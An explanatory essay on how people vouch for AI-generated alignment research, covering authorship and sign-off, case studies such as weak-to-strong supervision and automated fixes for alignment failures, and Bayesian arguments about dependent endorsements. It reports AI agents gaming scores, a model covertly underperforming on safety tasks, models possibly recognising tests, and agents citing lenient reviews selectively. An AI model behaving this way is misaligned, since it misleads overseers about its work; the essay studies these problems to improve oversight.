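# Human researchers vouching for AI-generated alignment research they cannot fully check

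## What does it mean to vouch for AI-generated alignment research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. It concerns a system's aims rather than its skill or morals. An AI that organises a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with its user, to use an example from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Alignment researchers design tests for deception, for instance, or look for training methods that stop a model from flattering its users. Few people do this work. Transformer cites an estimate that about 100 people were working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025.

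AI developers plan to hand a growing part of alignment research to AI systems. In 2023 a team at OpenAI under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", because they expected that people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team later fell apart, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher and adds that such a system could also do safety or alignment research. Anthropic, where Leike now leads the alignment science team, argues similarly in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that safety research has to keep pace because AI has begun to build AI. Anthropic already has working automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and write up alignment experiments.

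Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt progress on alignment would match the acceleration in AI capabilities. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher who favours automating alignment research, concedes a circularity in the plan: an AI able to help much with safety could also do great harm, so its developers must already have aligned it to a fair degree before they can use it.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches how developers might automate alignment research. They first build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Each generation of agents then helps to gather evidence that the next is safe, and people hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at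 every relevant task. At each step before the handover, somebody has to tell somebody else that the agents' research is good enough to act on.

### Five ways of vouching

Vouching for research (or endorsing it, or signing it off) means telling others that they can rely on it. A researcher who privately concludes that a result is right has not vouched for it. Vouching doesn't always mean claiming that a result is true, since a result can be good enough for some decisions but not others. Scientists and their employers vouch in several ways, which commit them to very different things.

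Authorship carries the most explicit duties. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets four conditions. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted it or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. A chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for anything, so the people who sign are responsible for AI-generated material. The guidance still leaves room for trust, since authors "should have confidence in the integrity of the contributions of their co-authors", which is less than having checked them. These rules are for medical journals and do not bind an AI company that publishes on its own blog.

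The preprint repository arXiv has a similar policy. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote in May 2026 that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however the authors produced them. Research Information reports that clear evidence of unchecked AI output can lead to a one-year ban. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police this at scale. The rule also works best on obvious errors, such as references to papers that do not exist, and less well on a bad inference from a sound experiment, which does not show as clearly that the output went unchecked.

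A peer reviewer commits to less. The reviewer advises an editor or a conference on whether to publish, usually anonymously, and does not answer for the result afterwards. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes peer review as a second look that takes an expert several hours and assumes the authors have already checked the work themselves. It is unclear how much this second look covers. According to *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), more than 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, contained hundreds of AI-hallucinated references in total. References are among the easiest things to check. The same paper cites an analysis suggesting that 21% of the reviews at ICLR, another such conference, may be AI-generated. If so, some of the checking credited to human reviewers was done by AI.

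In internal sign-off, a person with authority inside an organisation declares a result sound enough to build on, or a system safe enough to release. OpenAI writes that people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". This form of vouching has the most direct consequences and is often the hardest for an outsider to trace to a person. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on those two models, in which OpenAI introduces its key findings with "we determined that" and names nobody. Fortune remarked on the same lack of named individuals in *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published under the company's name alone.

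People who praise research publicly, in an interview or a post, risk only their reputation. Nobody requires them to have read the whole work or to disclose how much of it they read.

Serving on an advisory body ties a researcher even less closely to any particular result. Advisers lend their names to an organisation or programme, and readers may assume they also vouch for whatever it publishes. ICMJE's guidance on acknowledgements addresses a smaller version of this problem. It includes scientific advisers among the people whom authors may thank but should not list as authors. Because an acknowledgement "may imply endorsement" of a study's data and conclusions, it advises editors to require written permission from everyone thanked.

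### Why the expert cannot check everything

Experts used to learn something from a quick look at a paper, because fluent, well-organised writing suggested careful research. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that generative AI has broken this link, since polished writing now takes no effort. Experts now have to check the research itself, and several things make that difficult.

One is the quantity of work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was, by its own count, running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner write in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that their agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. They therefore had each agent write a short paper on its method before any result was in, so that a person could at least understand what the agent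 had tried. This is sensible, but reading a description of an experiment is a different check from repeating it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that when researchers submit their work, whatever they leave unchecked passes to the reviewers, who cannot reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis either.

Researchers' skills are also limited. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI-assisted paper with a theorem and an experiment. One researcher checks the central lemma, another runs the code, a reading group notices that one of the comparisons is unfair, and a later team finds that the result holds only under narrower conditions. Their findings are scattered across private notes, code repositories and social media, and a later reader who cannot piece them together judges the paper by its authors' names, their institution and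 the venue. Some future alignment research may be even harder to check, if it rests on arguments that no human can follow.

Researchers may also lack the access they need to check the work. A scientist outside the company cannot repeat an experiment on a model that the company has not released, or inspect training data that it keeps secret. Staff can face limits too. From 7 August 2026, OpenAI allowed its Astra model to run only in higher-security research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

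More reviewers, a wider range of specialists and a copy of the model would largely fix these shortages, but reviewers would still lack a ground truth, a known correct answer to compare the result with. Developers cannot safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals read from inside the network, or weaker models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. They then judge how far the findings apply to the real case. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though it can quantify many kinds of failure.

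### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and overall safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues describe this difficulty in terms partly taken from Leike. They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer, as they do about what a paper's findings imply.

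People can often judge results reliably without clear criteria of success. Most can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, although few could write down the rule they use. But on what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which also lack clear criteria, human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers erred at random, a second and a third reviewer would tend to correct the first, whereas reviewers who share a blind spot will approve the same bad result. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light. Experiment and a better theory eventually corrected this mistake. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because they might discover their mistake only by releasing a dangerous system.

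The two kinds of task overlap in practice. Even the apparently crisp task of probing a model for bad behaviour requires an agent to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations, how to interpret ambiguous transcripts and what to report, and each decision affects whether the experiment shows anything. To minimise such judgements, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce failures for which public benchmarks exist, so that they could use scores to determine whether a fix worked. An endorser of that work can be fairly sure of the score. Whether a better score on a deception benchmark means a less deceptive model in ordinary use is a fuzzier question, which the team partly addressed with a benchmark that the agents never saw and with open-ended audits.

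Combining many pieces of research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely an AI system is to be safe, may be the fuzziest task of all. Bowkis and colleagues use a narrower version, the probability that the next agent is not scheming given the evidence. An overall assessment may be a structured safety case, a risk report or one person's considered judgement. It should be calibrated, so that about 95 in 100 of the systems that assessors rate 95% likely to be safe turn out to be safe.

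A set of individually decent papers does not guarantee this. Suppose each of ten papers has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. All ten will mislead together about once in ten million cases if those chances are independent, but one time in five if all the risk comes from a single assumption they share. A reviewer who reads only one paper, however carefully, cannot tell which situation the assessors are in.

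Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples but do not measure how often experts misjudge alignment research, though they list experiments that could. Their argument applies even if the agents are honest, as long as reviewers can make mistakes, and they do not consider deliberate sabotage. OpenAI has since found, however, that its GPT-6 Astra model does less on coding tasks with a safety framing, in findings quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

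### An invented endorsement chain

Most people who rely on a piece of research have not examined it. They rely on someone who relied on someone else. An endorsement chain is a series of people or systems connected in this way. The following example is invented, including its numbers.

An AI agent designs a test for deception. It puts a new model in 400 situations where lying would give the model an advantage, and counts the lies. The model lies in 2% of them, compared with 11% for its predecessor. The agent then writes a 60-page paper concluding that the new model rarely deceives. Here is what happens to the paper next.

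| Link | What happens | Checked at this link | Taken on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agent | Builds and runs the test, writes the paper | The code runs; the figures match the logs | That the 400 situations resemble real use |
| Researcher | Spends an afternoon on the paper and tells the team lead that it looks sound | The statistics; the scoring of 20 transcripts | The other 380 transcripts, the code, the resemblance to real use |
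| Team lead | Talks to the researcher for half an hour and signs | That the researcher is competent and has no open worries | The entire paper |
| Authors of the safety report | Cite the paper as one of ten pieces of evidence that the model is safe | That a sign-off exists; that they have copied the 2% correctly | The paper's soundness, and its independence from the other nine |
| Board or regulator | Reads the report and allows the release | That the report covers deception and cites reviewed work | Everything beneath the report |

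Everyone in the chain is honest and does roughly what the job allows. But the checking drops off quickly from one person to the next, and nearly all of it covers crisp questions. The decision depends on a fuzzy one, whether 2% on this test is much evidence of how the model will behave after release, and nobody in the chain settles it. The researcher may well have had a view on it, with reservations, but the team lead got only "looks sound", which became "internally reviewed" in the safety report.

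Suppose the agent stored the test in a file with the word "deception" in its name, and the model could see that name. Bowkis and colleagues give almost exactly this mistake as an example of one that an AI might make and a human researcher probably would not. The model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour, in which case the 2% is a poor guide to how often it lies when it does not detect a test. The researcher could have found the fault by opening the folder of code, but nothing that reached the team lead, the report's authors or the board would have revealed it.

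If the agent had chosen a harmless file name, the same people would have made the same checks, and the board would have received the same report with the same approvals. What does the board learn from those approvals?

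## What AI-generated alignment research have people vouched for so far?

Unlike in the invented chain, an outsider can at least partly reconstruct who checked what in several real studies, because the researchers published their methods. The three best-documented cases are from 2026. In two, researchers working with Anthropic vouched for what AI agents had found. In the third, experts read two AI-written papers and rejected both.

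### Weak-to-strong supervision

Weak-to-strong supervision uses a weak AI model in place of a human to study, on a small scale, how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Researchers train a strong model on the weaker model's answers, many of them wrong, and measure how far the strong model surpasses the weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train the strong model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

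They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) / (ceiling − teacher's performance)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's. In a made-up example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right closes 15 of the 20 points between them, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

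The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Both models were small and openly available. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then worked on the problem, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. After five days, or about 800 hours of combined work, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost roughly $18,000.

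The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is large, but the comparison was uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, and they were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them gamed the score. One trick was to flip a single prediction, resubmit, and see whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answer. Another was to repeat the training with many random seeds (arbitrary starting values) and keep the luckiest run. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and stopped using the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers had predicted none of this. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries, but there is no way to confirm from the scores that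 it found them all.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on maths and coding tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second scored 0.75 on maths and made results worse on coding. This is decent evidence that the best method did more than exploit one dataset. It isn't conclusive, because Wen and colleagues found that some ideas that exploited quirks of the maths and coding data also did well on the harder problems set aside to test them.

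They had less success at production scale, where a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training infrastructure produced an improvement of half a point, which was within the noise. The two accounts differ on which method was tried. Anthropic's post describes it as the agents' most effective method, whereas the technical report describes it as one of the top performers and lists its PGR as 0.78. Someone who read only the post would conclude that the best method had failed at scale, but the technical report describes a trial of a different one.

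Wen and colleagues write that the agents' ideas are still understandable, and that understanding and verifying them takes far less time than coming up with them would. They don't describe how they verified the ideas. Their main claim is that the agents "outperform human researchers" on this problem and that automating this kind of research is already practical. Anthropic adds that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result does not mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

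### Fixes for ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader task. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. The researchers averaged this over three to five benchmarks, so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them.

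People chose the failures and the benchmarks. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 test items and 25 model responses to check whether the answer key was right and whether the test brought out the behaviour it was supposed to measure. The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When the team let agents develop methods using only one test of prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the material a model is processing), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second, related test and widened the gap by 12% on a third, neither of which the agents had used.

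AI models did most of the checking after that. One monitor read the code for each method before it ran, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. A third went through the logs of all 1,601 methods afterwards and flagged 39 as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 was among the winners the team reported. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had done the research, made the final decision on each flag. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, on the grounds that this model's attempts to cheat still tend to show in its written reasoning. That may be right, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It introduces a benchmark for locating reward hacks, which are ways of raising a score without doing the intended task, and reports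 that current research agents were not good enough at it.

The main result looks solid. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also ran open-ended audits, in which one AI model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and grades the worst thing it does. The methods helped on almost every failure in these audits too, but a higher benchmark score didn't always mean a better audit score. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well as the winner (5.4 against 5.7 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer). The team tested only four methods on each of two failures, so it treats the link between the two scores as an open question.

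They also compared the agents with people. Twenty-eight researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and so partly reflects luck. Anthropic's announcement repeats the point about revision, but its chart for deception compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans, which is an average over six researchers' proposals. The announcement also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

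The claim about side effects grew stronger from the paper's appendix to its abstract, and again in Anthropic's own announcement. Safety training can make a model less useful, so the team rejected any method that clearly lowered its general abilities. According to the appendix, this check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall is small enough to be chance, but ten out of ten is harder to explain that way. If each result were an independent coin flip, the odds would be about one in a thousand, though the runs weren't fully independent because some started from the same model. The abstract describes the result as "largely preserving general capability", and the announcement says Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities".

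Chen and colleagues have since narrowed their claims. In August 2026, they published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The current title drops "reliably" and covers only well-characterised failures, and the sentence about benchmarks no longer calls them objective. However, the body of the paper still describes the agents as mitigating failures "reliably". Researchers should narrow an endorsement when they have doubts about it, but people who read only the August version may not know about the change.

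In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. Anthropic calls the winning recipe roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the paper notes that the team worked on and measured only ten failures, and that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. The production procedure also has to address other failures, such as political bias.

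### Two papers that the experts rejected

Open-ended research questions have no score that someone could read off to vouch for an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The study tests AI research in general, but one question is close to alignment: it concerns the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle.

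Both questions came from papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. Claude Opus 4.8 was given each question along with six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and access to GPUs, and was told to write a paper fit for a leading conference. Those researchers then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

These researchers were unusually well placed to vouch for the agent's work. They had spent months on the same question, so they knew which approaches were obvious and what others had already done. The agent could not look up their findings because these were not yet online. Ordinary peer review offers much less assurance. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that are accepted.

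Reviewers graded the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and both sets of reviewers were confident. They objected to the reasoning but had no complaint about the engineering. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers and run hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented data. But in the second paper, the agent tried a handful of ways to use a model's internal signals and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Someone who checked only that the code ran and the figures matched would have found little wrong.

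These judges had weaknesses too. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they may have preferred their own approach, and they co-authored the study that reports their verdicts. The sample is also tiny, though a run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions went wrong in nearly all the same ways. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished drafts provides some support for the verdicts, since it raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. But nobody gave it a good paper to review, so it might have rejected one of those as well.

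The agents also consulted outside AI reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports while giving too little weight to the harsher reviews.

### Other cases up to late 2026

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already described an agent that repairs safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with minimal human help. They judged it by how often the repaired model still failed, so their claim resembles the one Chen and colleagues made.

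A much larger experiment ran from August to November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints. Over 12 weeks, 936 AI agents published 936 studies, some of them on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on training methods. People chose the broad themes and the agents did the rest. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, more than 40 co-authors reported that the agents' work scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and lower on novelty. They also reported that 20% of the agents' papers had a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers.

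Two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers without knowing who had written what, according to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). They gave the agents 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the humans 7.00. There is good reason to distrust the agents' score. In the same study, agents that reviewed one another's manuscripts from the text alone overlooked errors in the code, while a journal run by one group of agents caught such errors by running the code. Judges who only read a paper may well be rewarding a rigorous style. The 40 or so co-authors vouched for findings about the whole collection, not for any particular one of its 936 papers. People still had to go through the papers separately to decide which results deserved attention.

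Developers also report on their agents' research in aggregate, through risk reports and staff surveys. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Aggregate figures like these don't identify an alignment result that a named person has vouched for.

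### Which claims did a score settle?

A test score settles a claim if anyone who accepts the test must also accept the claim. Much of what people said about these studies goes beyond what the scores can settle.

| Case | Settled by a score | Resting on someone's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | The agents reached 0.97 and the human baseline 0.23; the production trial showed no clear gain | The researchers caught the gaming that mattered; two small models are a fair stand-in for people and smarter AI |
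| Ten alignment failures | The best methods improved the benchmark results, including on an unseen test | The benchmarks capture deception and the rest; the monitors caught most of the cheating; the loss in other abilities is acceptable |
| Two rejected papers | Nothing about the quality of the research | The papers do not answer their questions |
| The alphaXiv studies | How the AI judges rated the papers | The agents' work is more rigorous than the human work |

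The middle column is less solid than it looks because some of its scores are judgements. An AI model graded the audits and some of the benchmarks in the second case. Turning a judgement into a number makes it repeatable, but a model that overlooks a certain kind of problem will overlook it every time.

Who endorses a paper matters mostly in the right-hand column. Anyone with the code, the models and enough computing power can rerun a benchmark, regardless of who signed the paper. But the signatories have to judge for themselves whether the benchmark captures deception, which is one of the fuzzy questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Both Anthropic teams say their results may not carry over to problems without a clear score, so they have not vouched for work on those harder problems.

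*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, making particular systems more aligned, and conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. The work that people have endorsed here is of the first two types. An endorsement of an AI's conceptual research would leave the middle column almost empty.

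## Is an expert's endorsement evidence beyond the argument endorsed?

When no score can settle a claim, a reader has the AI system's argument and an expert's endorsement of it. The expert usually formed that opinion by reading the same argument. If the argument would have convinced the expert whether or not it was correct, a reader who counts the endorsement as further evidence is counting the argument twice.

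### How far an approval should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this worry precise. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 50% becomes odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1:

odds after the endorsement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(endorsement | result is sound) / P(endorsement | result is flawed)

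P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true. Here, a result is sound if it is good enough to rely on for the decision at hand.

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent has submitted 200 alignment results, half of them sound, so each result has a 50% chance of being sound before anyone vouches for it. An endorser approves 90% of the sound results and 40% of the flawed ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. Of the 130 approved results, 90 are sound, so an approval raises the probability to 69%.

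A laxer endorser might also approve 90% of sound results but let 85% of flawed ones through. The ratio then falls to 1.06 and the probability rises only to 51%. An approval from this person is almost no evidence, because nearly everything gets one. Most of the difference between endorsers comes from the false-endorsement rate, which is the share of flawed results that an endorser approves. A persuasive AI system could push that rate from 40% towards 85% without the endorser noticing. A stricter endorser who approves only 45% of sound results and 5% of flawed ones has a ratio of 9, so an approval raises the probability to 90%, but this endorser also rejects more than half of the sound results.

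An expert's refusal to endorse a result is also evidence. If the lax endorser turns a result down, the probability that it is sound drops from 50% to 40%, a much bigger change than an approval would have made. But readers outside a company probably see few refusals, because companies have little reason to publish work that fails internal review.

The probability that an endorsed result is sound depends heavily on how often the agent's results are sound in general. If only one in five were, a ratio of 2.25 would raise the probability from 20% to 36%, and the endorsed result would still probably be flawed. Readers also seldom know an endorser's rates. Someone who thinks the false-endorsement rate is equally likely to be 40% or 85% should use the average, 62.5%, which gives a probability of 59%, so a careful endorser's endorsement loses about half of its effect when readers can't tell that the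 endorser is careful.

### Goldman's non-discriminating reflector

The agent submitted all 200 results as correct, so each endorsed result has two opinions behind it, the agent's and the endorser's. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) worked out when a second opinion adds anything to a first. He wanted to know how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree, and whether they should just side with the majority.

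Call the experts X and Y, and the claim H. If both accept H, the combined likelihood ratio is the product of two parts:

what X adds = P(X accepts H | H is true) / P(X accepts H | H is false)

what Y adds = P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false)

Suppose Y is a slavish follower of a guru, X, and accepts whatever X accepts, true or false. The probability that Y agrees with X is then 1 whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence to X's opinion. The same holds for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is no higher when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Such a person can still be a reliable source, since someone who copies every opinion of a reliable guru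 is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Goldman's formula was meant for people, but it applies equally well when X is an AI agent and Y is a human endorser. The endorsement adds evidence only if the endorser is more likely to approve the agent's result when it is right than when it is wrong. The endorser with the 85% false-endorsement rate is very nearly a non-discriminating reflector, despite reading every paper and forming their own verdict on each.

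Suppose a second human endorser has the same approval rates as the first, 90% for sound results and 40% for flawed ones. If their verdicts are conditionally independent, the second approval raises the probability that a result is sound from 69% to 84%, because both would approve 81 of the 100 sound results and 16 of the 100 flawed ones. Conditional independence means that if we already know whether a result is sound, one person's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. If the second endorser only repeats the first, the probability stays at 69%. An endorser who trusts the first but still looks for problems would fall in between. Of the results the first approved, this person might approve 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones, which would raise the probability to 73%.

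The word "conditionally" matters because good endorsers will often agree simply by both being right. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of two people who each answer correctly five times in six. They must reach the same conclusion at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Frequent agreement is therefore no sign that one is copying the other. Better evidence of copying is that they agree on wrong answers more often than chance would produce.

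The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a reader can presume experts are independent unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two experts in the same field very often take their views from the same third person or group, even if neither has influenced the other. His objection seems right, and the problem is worse in alignment research because so few people work in it.

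According to Goldman, an expert can avoid merely reflecting another expert's opinion in two ways. One is to reach a conclusion independently, as when two scientists run separate experiments on the same question. The other is to listen to the first expert's reasons and agree only after thinking of objections that this expert never considered and finding that they fail. People who endorse AI-generated research usually do the second. How much their endorsement adds depends on whether they can think of objections that the AI missed, which becomes harder as AI systems get better at anticipating objections.

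Goldman also considers an extreme view on which scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with other scientists and do not reflect the world at all. If that were true, nobody who knew it could learn anything from scientists' agreement. He reasonably sets this view aside for science in general, but a milder version is harder to dismiss for the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. On such a task, an endorser may have no access to the right answer except through the AI's argument, and may be unable to tell a good argument of that kind from a bad one.

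### Does dependence always cancel an opinion?

Many philosophers accept a general principle, resembling Goldman's result, that an opinion completely dependent on another adds no support for what both people believe. Adam Elga calls a similar claim "completely uncontroversial". But David Coady and Jennifer Lackey deny that dependence always removes an opinion's value as evidence, and Coady criticizes Goldman's argument in particular.

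Experts can rely on the same source without relying on it alone. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate, Alves and Posselt imagine two experts who separately read a new book containing the only evidence for some claim, and who both come to accept the claim. A layperson who hears from both has more reason to believe it than one who hears from a single expert, because each expert used their own expertise to judge the book. Ordinary endorsement of an AI-written paper looks similar. It would be wrong to count two endorsers as one just because they read the same paper, though shared blind spots make their agreement worth less.

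Lackey's main argument is about opinions that depend completely on another person's. Barnett discusses it using the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Anna gives one answer, Beth and Chad give another, and all three are about equally good at logic. Beth and Chad's answer seems more likely to be right because two people gave it, until the student learns that Chad copied from Beth.

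Lackey thinks it matters how Chad copied. If he first checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was a good person to copy from, he relied on her autonomously, in Lackey's term. His agreement then adds some support to Beth's answer, since nobody checked Anna's answer or her reliability in this way. If he copied blindly, Lackey agrees that his answer is worthless, but attributes this to his irrationality. A person who would have copied anyone was never Beth's equal as a source, so we don't need a special principle about dependence.

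Barnett is not persuaded that we can do without one. Chad copies Beth blindly, so he is exactly as accurate as she is. If accuracy is what makes people equals, then he is her equal, and we need another explanation for why his answer adds nothing. Barnett's other example involves no irrationality. Millions of people tell the sex of chickens from the way they strut, using a rule that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If one of these people judges a chicken to be male, a listener should be 90% confident that it is, and should remain 90% confident even if all the others look at it and agree. None of them copied anybody, and each may have discovered the rule alone, but they were bound to agree because they all use the same method.

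Barnett counts one opinion as completely dependent on another if someone who knew the set-up could have predicted the first with certainty from the second. This definition handles Lackey's cases well. If Chad checks Beth's work but never changes an answer, his agreement adds no evidence for a reader who knows that. If he finds and corrects half of her mistakes and leaves her right answers alone, he is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, close to the first endorser's 2.25.

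Being unpredictable isn't enough, however. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it lands on six, when he gives the opposite answer. Nobody can be sure what he will write, and he is still right more often than not if Beth is reliable enough. But a reader who has seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether the die landed on six. Readers likewise learn nothing about a paper from a reviewer who rejects one in six at random. To meet Goldman's condition, the reviewer must be more likely to reject a flawed paper than a sound one.

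Lackey's examples do not refute Goldman. She is right that a person can rely heavily on a source and still provide evidence, so it is a mistake to discount an endorser merely for having started from the AI's paper. But in each case where the dependent opinion adds evidence, it does so because the person might have disagreed, and was more likely to disagree if the source was wrong.

### Experts who think for themselves

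In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that there is some value in experts not letting each other's opinions influence them. He calls an expert autonomous about a claim to the extent that other experts' verdicts do not directly influence what that expert accepts. An expert who is convinced by a colleague's reasons is still autonomous in this sense.

Autonomy is a standard for what experts tell others, and they may privately believe something else. Dellsén's example is a doctor who gives a second opinion. She may set aside her colleague's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if that diagnosis affects what she believes overall. Autonomy may not make her more accurate, but it makes her agreement more useful to the patient, who has already heard from her colleague. In later work, Dellsén adds that autonomy has this value only for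 people whom others might consult, which describes endorsers well.

Dellsén also tries to prove that agreement among more autonomous experts is better evidence. He measures how strongly a group's verdicts depend on each other as follows:

dependence = P(all members accept H) / product of each member's own probability of accepting H

A value of 1 means that the verdicts are unrelated, and higher values mean that the members tend to accept the same things. He then compares two groups, assuming that each expert is as likely as a counterpart in the other group to accept H, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on H when it is true. It follows mathematically that H is more probable when the less dependent group agrees on it.

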